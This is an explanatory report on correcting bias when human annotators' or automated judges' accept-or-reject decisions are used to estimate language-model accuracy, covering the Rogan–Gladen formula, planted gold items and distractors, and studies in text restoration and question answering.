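# Estimating language-model accuracy from human plausibility judgements: sources of bias and how to correct them

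## How accept-or-reject judgements become an accuracy figure

A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text, such as an answer to a question, a few lines of code, or the words missing from a damaged manuscript. Its accuracy is the share of its suggestions that are right. When every question has one short answer, a computer can check the model's suggestions. Otherwise, researchers often show each suggestion in its context to an annotator, a person who accepts or rejects it, and report the share accepted as the model's accuracy.

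Annotators reject some correct suggestions and accept some incorrect ones, so the reported figure can be lower or higher than the model's true accuracy. Researchers can measure how often each mistake happens by mixing in suggestions they already know to be correct or incorrect, and can then adjust the figure.

### Why exact matching is too strict

Exact matching is the cheap alternative to asking people. A computer compares the model's output with a stored reference answer and counts it as right only if the two are identical, character for character. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a comparison of many models on many tasks, uses this rule for some tests and, for others, a slightly looser one that ignores capitalization, punctuation, spacing and articles.

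Either rule fails when more than one answer is acceptable. In *Filling the Gaps in Ancient Akkadian Texts*, Lazar, Saret and colleagues (2021) trained a model to restore missing text on broken clay tablets from Mesopotamia. Researchers test such a model by masking (hiding) a surviving phrase and having the model fill the gap. In one example, from an English translation of a tablet, the masked phrase was "of the former" and the model offered "of the previous". Most readers would accept that answer, but exact matching gives it zero, the same score as gibberish.

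Lazar and colleagues add that longer gaps have more reasonable fillings, which may explain part of the drop in scores on long gaps. Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues (2026), in *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models*, doubt that this explains most of the drop. They argue that if the model were ranking good alternatives above the original wording, the original should still appear lower in its list of ten candidates, and on long gaps it mostly does not. This argument is somewhat persuasive, though a long gap may have far more than ten good fillings.

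In question answering, measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether answers are scored by exact matching or by people. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, had people judge 12 systems' answers to 301 questions from a standard test set. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, got 12.6% of the questions right by exact matching and 71.4% by human judgement. It tended to reply in long statements, which almost never match a stored answer of two or three words. DPR, an older system that copies its answers out of retrieved passages, rose only from 45.9% to 58.8%. Exact matching therefore lowers some scores more than others, and it can put the systems in the wrong order. Under human judgement, a version of InstructGPT that had seen 64 worked examples took first place from the system that led under exact matching.

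More than half of the answers that exact matching wrongly rejected meant the same as the stored answer. Others differed in meaning but were still correct. For example, one system answered "Jicheng" when asked what Beijing was previously called, which was not on the list of accepted answers.

Sometimes the stored answers are wrong. In *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) manually rechecked the stored answers to 100 questions that other researchers had used to test Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They concluded that a third or more of the model's apparent errors came from stored answers that were incorrect or debatable.

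### From a decision to a percentage

In the human procedure, an annotator sees a context, such as a passage with a marked gap, and a few suggestions below it. The annotator decides separately whether each suggestion fits, and each decision is a plausibility judgement. Lazar and colleagues give an imagined example using the gap described above. The model suggests "of the first", "of the previous" and ", your father". The annotator accepts the first two suggestions and rejects the third, so the model scores 2/3 on this gap.

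The acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of suggestions across all the gaps that annotators accept. If they see 50 gaps with three suggestions each and accept 90 of the 150 suggestions, then *a* = 90/150 = 60%. Calling the model 60% accurate assumes that the annotators made no mistakes, or that they accepted as many wrong suggestions as they rejected right ones.

Small changes in the question change the accuracy figure. If annotators must pick the best suggestion, a good one is not chosen when a better one is also offered. Some studies allow more than two replies. Annotators for *SMILE* (2025), a proposed method of scoring answers, could mark a response as "unclear"; the instructions give the example of "person" where the stored answer is "man". Researchers have to decide whether "unclear" counts as a yes or a no before they can compute an acceptance rate from such data.

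Several fields use such judgements. In text restoration, scholars mark which proposed readings of a damaged document are plausible. In code review, programmers accept or reject a model's proposed changes to a program. In question answering, annotators mark which of a model's answers are correct. *Inferential Question Answering* (2026) used annotators this way to check labels that another language model had assigned.

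### Three standards of correctness

"Right" has at least three meanings in this work, and studies do not always say which one they intend.

- **Identity**: the suggestion is the same as the original or the stored answer.
- **Acceptability**: a competent reader, taking proper care, would agree that the suggestion fits its context.
- **Truth**: what the suggestion states is the case. For code, the equivalent is that the program works.

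In a deed of exchange from medieval Bologna, the people handing over a piece of land promise, together with their heirs, to defend the new owners' right to it. Zhang and colleagues masked part of the Latin word for "heirs". One model filled the gap so that the word became "brothers", and another produced "successors". A palaeographer (a specialist in old handwriting) judged both perfectly acceptable in grammar and context. "Brothers" is therefore acceptable but not identical to the original word. It is also untrue, since a historian who printed it would misreport who had to honour the guarantee.

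Whether a reading is acceptable depends on how much evidence the reader is supposed to weigh. The gap in the deed had room for six letters, but restoring "successors" takes ten. The palaeographer set aside the size of the gap when judging these readings, but a colleague who measured it could have rejected "successors".

In the Beijing question, the answer "Jicheng" was correct but did not match the reference answer. Other answers read well but are false. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT named Jack Nicholson and supplied plenty of detail, but Kamalloo and colleagues point out that Nicholson won in 1976. Similar problems arise in code. A line that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year looks fine to a hurried reviewer but gives the wrong result for 1900, while a correct rule written in a different order from the original works but fails an exact-match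 test.

Some researchers deliberately measure plausibility without considering truth. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (Eichel and Schulte im Walde, 2023) counts eating a pebble as plausible and eating a skyscraper as implausible, and states that truth plays no part in the measurement. This is reasonable to study, and the resulting percentage misleads only when a reader takes it for a rate of true statements.

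There are also arguments for preferring acceptability. Zhang and colleagues observe that when a text is really damaged, the original is lost, so any reading that fits in grammar, content and length should count as valid. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) go further, arguing that the correct answer to a question about everyday life should simply be the one people find most plausible. One of their questions asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. Five people rated each option from 1 to 5, and "proud" had the highest average, 4.8, ahead of "relieved" and "accomplished", but it is not the official answer. The top-rated option differed from the official one in 22.4% of the 250 questions they examined. Many of these mismatches came from ambiguous questions rather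 than from mistakes by the raters or in the answer key.

The choice of standard can change a result substantially. McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026), in *Apollo Restore*, tested a model that restores ancient Greek texts on real gaps that modern editors had already filled. On papyri from everyday life, such as receipts and letters, the model's first choice matched the editor's reading 63.0% of the time. Where the two differed, experts who did not know which was which judged the model's reading at least as good in 36.7% of cases. The model therefore scores 63% for identity with the editor, but about 77% on a kind of acceptability that counts the matches as equally good and adds 36.7% of the remaining 37.0%. Its score for truth is unknown, because nobody knows what the scribes wrote in those gaps and the editors' readings are conjectures too. McGovern and colleagues describe the expert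 study as a measure of plausibility, not correctness.

The order of two models can change as well. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, gave 10,000 reading-comprehension questions to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini led 86.66 to 85.21 on exact matching, but Claude led 92.81 to 91.67 once answers that failed to match could earn credit for having the same meaning as the stored answer. When judged on whether the passage supported their answers, the two practically tied, at 98.02 for Gemini and 97.96 for Claude. The judge was another language model that gave partial credit, so the last two pairs of scores are not percentages of correct answers, but they still show how much the result depends on what the judge is asked.

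Even when a study aims to measure truth, its designers must decide how much of an answer has to be true. The guidelines in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) tell annotators to pass any response that contains a stored answer, without checking its other claims, unless those claims are irrational. *SMILE* has a similar rule, under which a response that correctly names the soda in a picture as Coca-Cola passes, whatever else it claims about the brand. A study that required every claim to be true would fail some of those responses.

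Bias is the difference between the reported accuracy and the true accuracy, so it is undefined until someone has specified what counts as correct. An annotator who rejects "of the previous" is wrong if the standard is acceptability but right if it is identity. The standard also cannot be whatever the annotator accepts, because then no annotator could be wrong and the acceptance rate would be accurate by definition. Acceptability therefore has to be defined independently of the individual judgement, for example by the verdict of specialists who have time and reference works.

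### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Once a study has fixed its standard, every decision falls into one of four cells. The invented counts below are for a model that made 100 suggestions.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong suggestions | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 49 | 51 | 100 |

The model's true accuracy, θ, is 60/100, or 60%. The acceptance rate, *a*, is 49/100, or 49%. Reporting the acceptance rate as accuracy would understate the model's accuracy by 11 percentage points, because the annotators rejected 15 correct suggestions and accepted only 4 incorrect ones.

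Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of right suggestions that the annotators accept, here 45/60, or 0.75. They wrongly reject the other 1 − *s*, or 0.25. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of wrong suggestions that they accept, here 4/40, or 0.10. The discrimination gap, *s* − *f*, is how much more often they accept a right suggestion than a wrong one, here 0.65. Annotators who decided by coin toss would have a gap of about zero.

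In this report, "false positive" always means an annotator's acceptance of a wrong suggestion. Other authors use the term for mistakes by the model. Sekharan and colleagues, for example, use it for a model's answer to a question that cannot be answered from the passage.

Researchers see only the bottom row of the table. They know that annotators accepted 49 suggestions and rejected 51, but not how many in either group were right. To estimate the rest, they mix unmarked test items in with the model's suggestions. A gold item is a suggestion known to be right, such as the original "of the former". If annotators accept 15 of 20 gold items, the estimate of *s* is 15/20, or 0.75. A distractor is a suggestion known or presumed to be wrong, such as a phrase drawn at random from another text. Random phrases are presumed rather than known to be wrong because one will occasionally fit the gap by chance.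 If annotators accept 2 of 20 distractors, the estimate of *f* is 2/20, or 0.10.

Researchers can compute a corrected accuracy, which is an estimate of θ, from *a*, *s* and *f*. Asking a second annotator does not replace this correction, because the two annotators can make shared errors. If both accept the same 3 of the 4 wrong suggestions in the table, they agree on those three but are wrong about each.

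## How the two kinds of error combine, and the formula that reverses them

In the table above, annotators accepted a share *s* = 0.75 of the 60 right suggestions and a share *f* = 0.10 of the 40 wrong ones, which made 45 + 4 = 49 acceptances. The same sum works for any model:

*a* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

The equation follows from the definitions alone if *s* and *f* are the annotators' rates on this model's suggestions. It needs assumptions only when researchers measure the two rates on other items.

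Collecting the terms in θ gives *a* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)θ. The acceptance rate therefore rises in a straight line from *f* (here 10%) for a model that is always wrong to *s* (here 75%) for a model that is always right.

Subtracting θ from both sides of the first equation gives the bias:

*a* − θ = *f*(1 − θ) − (1 − *s*)θ

In the example, accepting wrong suggestions adds 4 points to the estimate and rejecting right ones subtracts 15, so the estimate is 11 points too low. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation for people who check a model's answers. Collecting more judgements does not reduce the bias, which depends on the error rates and not on the number of items.

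### The accuracy at which the errors cancel

The bias is zero when *f*(1 − θ) equals (1 − *s*)θ. Solving for θ gives the break-even accuracy:

θ* = *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*)

For the annotators in the example, the two kinds of error cancel out when the model's accuracy is 0.10/0.35, or about 29%. A less accurate model makes so many wrong suggestions that the wrong ones annotators accept outnumber the right ones they reject, so its acceptance rate is higher than its accuracy. A more accurate model has an acceptance rate lower than its accuracy.

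*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30. The judge is a language model instead of a human annotator, but the arithmetic is the same, and the two kinds of error cancel when true accuracy is 75%.

| True accuracy | Acceptance rate if *s* = 0.75, *f* = 0.10 | Acceptance rate if *s* = 0.90, *f* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
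| 10% | 16.5% | 36.0% |
| 30% | 29.5% | 48.0% |
| 60% | 49.0% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 58.8% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 68.5% | 84.0% |

Whether annotators underestimate a model therefore depends on both the annotators and the model. With the same judging habits, the annotators in the middle column underrate a model that is right 60% of the time and overrate one that is right 10% of the time. If a team tests an early version of its model and then a much better one, the bias can change sign between the two tests. Annotators will overrate some models unless they never accept a wrong suggestion, in which case *f* = 0 and the break-even point is zero. They will underrate some models unless they accept every right suggestion.

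The bias also equals (*f* + 1 − *s*)(θ* − θ), so its size depends on the sum of the two errors as well as on the break-even point θ*, which depends on their ratio. Annotators with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.02 also break even at 29%, but they underrate a 60% model by only about 2 points instead of 11.

### Working back to the true accuracy

In practice researchers know *a* and want θ. Taking *f* from both sides of *a* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)θ and dividing by *s* − *f* gives

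θ = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the earlier case, annotators accepted 90 of 150 suggestions, so *a* = 0.60. If planted items give *s* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.10, the corrected accuracy is (0.60 − 0.10)/(0.75 − 0.10) = 0.50/0.65, or about 0.77. At that accuracy, about 115 of the 150 suggestions are right and 35 are wrong. The annotators would accept about 86 of the right ones and 3 or 4 of the wrong ones, which matches the observed total of 90.

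The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which suggestions were right. In this example, about 29 of the 60 rejected suggestions were right, but an editor looking for usable readings would still have to go through all 60 again to find them.

Epidemiologists know the formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), a paper about medical tests that classify people as having a disease or not. The prevalence of the disease (the share of people who have it) takes the place of θ, and the share who test positive takes the place of *a*. Rogan and Gladen showed that the share testing positive is "a bad estimate" of prevalence and gave the adjustment. Ten years earlier, Gullen, Bearman and Johnson (1968) had suggested in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* that researchers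 who could specify the error rates could calculate the true disease rates from the observed ones.

The correction can also lower an estimate, as a recent medical example shows. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) applied it to 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections (*s* = 0.941) and given false positives for 1 of 32 uninfected people (*f* = 0.031). The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure, but it is very uncertain because *f* rests on a single false positive. With those error rates, the expected share of positive tests equals the true prevalence at about 35% and overstates any lower prevalence.

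The break-even point also explains a pattern in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers. The study used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. GPT-5.4 recognised 87.1% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others, so its break-even point is 20%. For pairs of AI reviewers, the raw rate of similar criticisms was around 20%, and the correction changed it by less than one point. For pairs that included a human reviewer, the raw rates were only 5 to 8%, and the correction changed them more, since the formula turns a raw 5% into about 2%.

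### When the formula breaks down

If annotators accept right and wrong suggestions equally often, *s* − *f* is zero and the formula divides by zero. No other formula could recover the true rate from the observed one, because, as Edwards and colleagues explain, the observed rate is then the same whatever the true rate is.

A small gap is nearly as bad. With *s* = 0.55 and *f* = 0.50, every model gets an acceptance rate between 50% and 55%. A rate of 52% implies an accuracy of 40%, and a rate of 53% implies 60%. One extra acceptance in a hundred therefore changes the estimate by 20 points, compared with about 1.5 points for the earlier gap of 0.65. A small gap also magnifies the effect of errors in *s* and *f*.

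An annotator can make mostly correct decisions and still have a small gap. If a model is right 90% of the time, an annotator who accepts every answer decides correctly 90% of the time but has a gap of zero. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had language models check each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Most of the checkers reliably accepted right answers, but several also accepted many wrong ones. On one set of questions with images, GPT-5.5 decided correctly 70% of the time, but its gap was only 0.44 because it accepted 84% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones.

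Rogan and Gladen held that a procedure counts as a test only if *s* is greater than *f*. The formula also works mathematically when *s* is smaller, as Edwards and colleagues confirmed across a grid of values. But if *s* is clearly smaller than *f* in an annotation study, it is more likely that someone swapped the "accept" and "reject" labels than that the annotators reliably prefer wrong answers.

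The formula can also produce an impossible accuracy. For a valid result, *f* must be below *s*, and the acceptance rate *a* must lie between them (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020, *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*). An acceptance rate below *f* makes the estimate negative, and one above *s* pushes it over 100%. With *s* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.10, for example, an acceptance rate of 6% gives −6%, and one of 80% gives 108%.

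The formula can give an accuracy below 0% or above 100%. Chance can cause this when the samples are small, especially if the model is very good or very bad. Otherwise, the measured error rates do not apply to the model's suggestions. For example, annotators who accept 75% of the gold items but 80% of the model's output may find the model's wording easier to accept than the original author's.

When the formula gives a result below 0 or above 100%, the usual remedy is to replace it with 0 or 100%. A reader who sees only "100%" will not know that the data contradicted the assumptions, so the original figure should appear beside it. Flor and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a range of possible values between 0 and 1 for each of θ, *s* and *f*, and uses the data to narrow those ranges. On about a million simulated data sets, its typical errors were similar to or slightly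 smaller than those of the Rogan–Gladen estimate, and its results never fell outside the 0–100% range. It does not correct error rates estimated from unrepresentative items.

### Comparing two models

Often the question is only which of two models is better. If the annotators have the same *s* and *f* on both, then *f* drops out when one acceptance rate is taken from the other:

*a*₁ − *a*₂ = (*s* − *f*)(θ₁ − θ₂)

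Gullen and colleagues give this equation for disease rates in two populations and credit it to work from 1956. With a discrimination gap of 0.65, models that are right 80% and 60% of the time get acceptance rates of 62% and 49%, so a lead of 20 percentage points shrinks to 13. As long as *s* is greater than *f*, errors of this kind can hide a real difference but cannot create or reverse one, apart from sampling variation. A study needs more judgements to detect the smaller difference.

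All of this depends on annotators having the same error rates for both models, but the rates can differ if one model's mistakes are more plausible than the other's. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 60%, and annotators accept 75% of right suggestions from either. A's mistakes are mostly gibberish, and annotators accept 10% of them. B's mistakes are fluent, and annotators accept 40% of them.

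| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Acceptance rate | 55.5% | 61% |
| Corrected with *f* = 0.10 for both | 70% | 78.5% |
| Corrected with each model's own *f* | 70% | 60% |

The worse model, B, has the higher acceptance rate by 5.5 points. Correcting both rates with the error rates that hold for A widens B's false lead to 8.5 points. A shared correction cannot fix a wrong ranking, because it subtracts the same number from both acceptance rates and divides both by the same number, which only widens the existing gap.

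Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, worked out how far such a correction misses. Write *s*ₘ and *f*ₘ for the rates that hold for a particular model, and *s* and *f* for the rates used in the correction. The error left in the corrected accuracy is

[θ(*s*ₘ − *s*) + (1 − θ)(*f*ₘ − *f*)] / (*s* − *f*)

For model B, the leftover error is 0.40 × 0.30/0.65, or 18.5 points. The order of two models reverses when the worse model's leftover error exceeds the better model's by more than the true difference between them. Here the order reverses because model B's leftover error is 18.5 points, the other model has none, and the true difference is only 10 points. Any mismatch produces a larger error when the gap in the denominator is small.

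Published examples of unequal error rates come mainly from automated judges. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled recordings of AI agents using websites. Three judges recognised 84 to 88% of successes among the shortest recordings but only 18 to 48% among the longest, so an agent that takes a roundabout route would lose credit for tasks it completed. In Ameur and colleagues' own partly simulated test of four agents, applying the same correction to every agent gave results that were wrong by as much as 24.5 points and failed to recover the true order in all 250 runs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real-data case in which sharing the error rates reversed the sign of a comparison, and warns that such a result can appear highly certain.

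The natural solution is to measure *s* and *f* separately for each model, as Edwards and colleagues advise for groups of patients. This removes the bias but adds noise, because each pair of rates is estimated from fewer items. Lee and colleagues used language models as judges to rank six chatbots by how often people preferred their replies, and estimated the judges' errors from 10% of the human votes. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw scores never gave the right order in 100 random splits of the data, and the corrected scores did so in 37. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the raw scores gave the right order in 86 splits, and the corrected scores in only 46. When 40% of the votes were used to estimate the errors, correction helped GPT-4.1 as well, raising the count from 61 to 75. When two models make similar kinds of mistakes, the raw ranking may therefore be safer to report, even though the raw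 percentages are biased.

### When the judge is a person

Most recent work on language models uses the formula to correct an automated judge and treats human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes it too. The corrected figure in such a study therefore estimates the share of answers that people would have accepted. If those people accept 75% of correct answers (*s* = 0.75) and 10% of incorrect ones (*f* = 0.10), a figure of 60% that is perfectly corrected for the machine's errors still needs to be corrected for the human errors, which raises it to 77%.

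The same algebra applies when the judge is a person, but the reference answers must come from another source. Choi and colleagues distinguish three situations. If human error is negligible, the acceptance rate needs no correction. If items with settled answers are available, researchers can use them to estimate the error rates and correct for them. If nothing is known about the errors, one judgement per suggestion is not enough to determine the accuracy. An acceptance rate of 60% could mean that every suggestion is right and annotators reject 40% of them, or that every suggestion is wrong and annotators accept 60% of them.

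Even rough bounds on *s* and *f* narrow the range of possible accuracies. If *s* is at least 0.70 and *f* is at most 0.20, an acceptance rate of 60% implies an accuracy between 50% and 86%. A study without planted items could at least report a range like this.

Annotators also differ from one another, whereas a fixed program with fixed instructions is the same judge for every model. If a strict annotator judges most of model A's suggestions and a lenient one judges most of model B's, the annotators' error rates will differ between the models even when the models' mistakes are equally convincing. Giving each annotator a random mixture of both models' suggestions, without saying which is which, removes this source of difference.

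Prediction-powered inference, an alternative to the Rogan–Gladen formula for automated judges, takes the judge's average error on a small sample with known answers and subtracts it from the acceptance rate. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, its estimates vary less than Rogan–Gladen's. But the sample must contain the same proportion of right answers as the model's output, and planted items contain whatever proportion the researchers chose. With equal numbers of gold items and distractors, the annotators in the worked example would have an average error of −7.5 points, and subtracting that would raise 60% only to 67.5%, well short of 77%. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses *s* and *f* separately, so the proportion of right answers in the sample does not bias the estimate. In simulations, Lee and colleagues varied that proportion from 25% to 75% and found that the Rogan–Gladen estimate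 stayed unbiased while prediction-powered inference did not.

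## Planting original text and random distractors among the suggestions

Researchers can measure *s* and *f*, both used in the correction formula, by testing annotators during their normal work. In their 2021 study of Akkadian, a language of ancient Mesopotamia, Lazar and colleagues hid the original text and a random piece of text among the model's suggestions for each gap. They used the results to propose a range of possible accuracies instead of a single corrected figure.

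### The Akkadian study

The texts came from Oracc, an online collection of about 10,000 transcribed cuneiform tablets. Lazar and colleagues trained a multilingual version of BERT, an early Google language model, to fill gaps in them. On the easiest task, filling in a single missing token (a word or part of one), the model's first five guesses included an exact match to the original 89% of the time. For one whole cuneiform sign, they included a match about half the time, and the rate fell sharply for longer gaps.

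The researchers suspected that some of the misses were good readings, so they turned to human judges. For every gap, the annotator saw five options in random order:

- three predictions by the model
- the original text, as the gold item
- a sequence from a random place in the Akkadian texts, as the distractor

The annotator marked each option plausible or implausible without knowing which was which.

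Two of the paper's authors, both professional Assyriologists, judged the Akkadian suggestions. Each made 350 decisions across 70 gaps, for 700 in all. The paper describes all of these as decisions about the model's "top 5" predictions, but the design implies that 420 were about predictions, 140 about originals and 140 about distractors. All the gaps came from royal inscriptions, a genre both judges know well. For comparison, two fluent English speakers judged suggestions from an English BERT for gaps in English translations of the tablets. Agreement was good in both languages, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.79 for Akkadian and 0.81 for English.

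On average, the Assyriologists accepted at least one of the three predictions for each gap of one or two signs, but only about one for every two gaps of three signs. In English, acceptance fell more slowly as gaps got longer. Lazar and colleagues conclude that the model could already help scholars with short gaps, which make up 57% of those in Oracc. However, an average of one accepted prediction per gap does not mean that every gap had one, since some may have had two or three and others none.

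In both languages and at most gap lengths, annotators rejected the original more often than they accepted the distractor. The paper reports the two rates only in a bar chart without numbers, so readers cannot calculate a precise corrected accuracy. The English speakers also rejected some originals, so the difficulty of reading a dead language cannot fully explain the rejections.

When the model's predictions included the original text, the researchers added another prediction to keep five different options. If they then scored only the three predictions that differed from the original, the model got no credit for predicting the original, and its acceptance rate came out too low. Counting the judgement on the original twice in these cases, once as a gold item and once as a prediction, corrects this bias.

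The annotators were also authors, so they presumably knew that every set contained exactly one original and one random sequence. Someone who knows this can identify the distractor by elimination, and may reject distractors more reliably than the model's own mistakes. Varying the number of planted items from gap to gap would prevent this. It matters less if annotators want the model to do well and are generous to every option, because they would also accept more distractors and the correction would account for that. The correction would not account for generosity only towards options they recognised as the model's.

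### The range method

In Lazar and colleagues' imagined example, described earlier, the annotator accepts two of the three predictions, so the model scores 2/3. The annotator also accepts the original, "of the former", and the distractor, "of Enlil's" (Enlil was a Mesopotamian god). The researchers would record the accepted distractor as a sign that this annotator overestimates the model.

On this one gap, *s* and *f* are both 1/1, so the correction formula gives no result. The error rates are useful only when researchers pool them over many gaps, as Lazar and colleagues did.

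They suggest combining the acceptance rate with both error rates to get a range that may contain the model's actual performance. They give no formula, but their chart shows accepted distractors as a bar below the acceptance rate and rejected originals as a bar above it. The range therefore runs from *a* − *f* to *a* + (1 − *s*). For the single gap, it runs from 2/3 − 1 = −1/3 to 2/3. For the earlier invented study with *a* = 0.60, *s* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.10, it runs from 50% to 85%.

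The true accuracy must lie inside this range if the annotators have the same *s* and *f* on the model's suggestions as on the planted items. The bias equation can be rearranged as

θ = *a* − *f*(1 − θ) + (1 − *s*)θ

Because θ is between 0 and 1, the amount subtracted is at most *f* and the amount added is at most 1 − *s*.

The range is much wider than it needs to be. Subtracting all of *f* would be correct only if every suggestion were wrong, and adding all of 1 − *s* would be correct only if every suggestion were right. The width of the range is 35 points in this example. It equals *f* + 1 − *s*, or one minus the discrimination gap, and collecting more judgements does not reduce it. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives a single estimate, 77%, from the same three numbers and the same assumption.

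The range can still contain the true accuracy when *s* and *f* are somewhat wrong. In the earlier comparison of two models, the shared correction put model B at 78.5% instead of 60%, because it used an *f* of 0.10 when the true value was 0.40. With the same wrong *f* and model B's acceptance rate of 61%, the range is 51% to 86%, which contains the true 60%. But if model B were right only 20% of the time, its acceptance rate would be 47% and the range would be 37% to 72%, which excludes the true 20%. The ranges also overlap too much to rank the two models, since model A's is 45.5% to 80.5%.

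Researchers who trust the planted items only as a worst case can treat *s* as a minimum and *f* as a maximum. The true accuracy then lies between (*a* − *f*)/(1 − *f*) and *a*/*s*, or 56% to 80% in this example. This range is 11 points narrower than the one from the Akkadian study's method and needs only those two limits. A study could report it beside the single corrected figure.

### Did the annotators underestimate the model?

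Lazar and colleagues conclude that humans tend to underestimate the model's accuracy, because their annotators rejected originals more often than they accepted distractors. But these two rates alone don't determine the direction of the bias, which also depends on how accurate the model is.

When 1 − *s* is larger than *f*, the break-even point θ* is below 50%, so the annotators underestimate any model that is right at least half the time. The Akkadian model's acceptance rates were around a third for short gaps and a sixth for three-sign gaps, so it may well have been right less than half the time.

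Researchers can check the direction of the bias without knowing θ. As long as *s* is greater than *f*, the acceptance rate and the true accuracy are on the same side of the break-even point. Annotators therefore underestimate the model exactly when *a* is greater than θ*, which is the same as

(1 − *s*)/*f* > (1 − *a*)/*a*

At an acceptance rate of one third, annotators must reject originals more than twice as often as they accept distractors, and at one sixth, more than five times as often. The table applies two invented values of *f* to the study's approximate acceptance rates, with *s* = 0.75 throughout.

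| Length of gap | Acceptance rate | Corrected accuracy if *f* = 0.10 | Corrected accuracy if *f* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two signs | 33% | 36% | 43% |
| Three signs | 17% | 10% | 20% |

With *f* = 0.10, the annotators slightly underestimate the model's accuracy on the shorter gaps but overestimate it on three-sign gaps. With *f* = 0.02, they underestimate it on both. Lazar and colleagues report that their annotators could usually rule out the distractor, so *f* may have been close to zero and their conclusion may be right. Without the numbers, that conclusion is better supported for short gaps than for long ones. The error rates may also change with gap length, and the 140 originals are spread over several lengths, which leaves at most a few dozen for measuring the rates at each length.

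The paper also gets the direction of another bias wrong. It calls exact matching "only an upper bound" on the model's ability to suggest reasonable completions, because the original text is often one of many good ones. But that makes the exact-match rate a lower bound, since every exact match is reasonable and so are some suggestions that don't match. The share of suggestions that don't match is an upper bound on the share that are unreasonable.

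A later study of medieval Latin by Zhang and colleagues supports the corrected reading. Its palaeographer judged between 13.3% and 24.9% of non-matching predictions plausible, depending on the model and on whether it was given the length of the gap. These percentages come from one person's judgements on five documents, and that person may have wrongly accepted some predictions or wrongly rejected others. But if even one of the accepted predictions really was acceptable, exact matching underestimated the model's accuracy.

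### Judging without planted items

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) describes a study without gold items that tested whether a model could write like an author of around 1914. Three experts each read 120 model answers and judged whether a writer of that time could plausibly have produced them. They accepted 80% of the answers from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on period prose, compared with 64% for GPT-4o and 48% for the ordinary GPT-4o-mini.

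The team could not tell whether an 80% acceptance rate was good, because the experts had not judged any genuine prose from the period. If the experts accepted only 80% of genuine passages, every answer from the trained model might be right. If they accepted all genuine passages and half of the anachronistic ones, only 60% of the answers would be right.

Underwood and colleagues then gave new experts sets of four unlabelled answers, one from each model and one from a real period source, and asked them to pick the real one. The experts picked the real passage 56% of the time and the trained model's answer 30% of the time. Guessing would have given 25% for each, so the experts could tell the difference, though not reliably. This test still doesn't provide *s* or *f*, because an expert who found two answers entirely plausible had to pass over one without judging it implausible. Mixing the genuine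 passages into the first task would have given an estimate of *s*, and passages with a known anachronism could have given *f*.

Researchers can plant the original only where it survives, so they have to use gaps they made themselves. McGovern and colleagues instead asked 20 specialists in ancient Greek texts to judge restorations of real damage, so they had no original to plant. In one part of the study, the specialists saw the top three readings from the new model and from an older one, shuffled together, and marked every reading they found plausible. The task was otherwise almost the same as in the Akkadian study.

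In the blind comparison with modern editors' readings described earlier, the specialists preferred the editor's reading in 55.2% of cases on everyday papyri. An editor's conjecture cannot replace a gold item, because a specialist who rejects it may be right. A study of this kind could add some artificial gaps to measure *s* and plant distractors in the real gaps.

### Attention checks and calibration items

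Many studies plant items for a different purpose, using deliberately easy attention checks to find and remove careless annotators. Eichel and Schulte im Walde had online workers rate the plausibility of short event descriptions in batches of 24, with one check added to each batch. The checks included "grandmother drinks tea" and "grandmother drinks stone", and the researchers discarded all the ratings of any worker who failed one. Even easy checks can be ambiguous, and the researchers later dropped "water cuts ball" because a high-pressure jet of water might do that.

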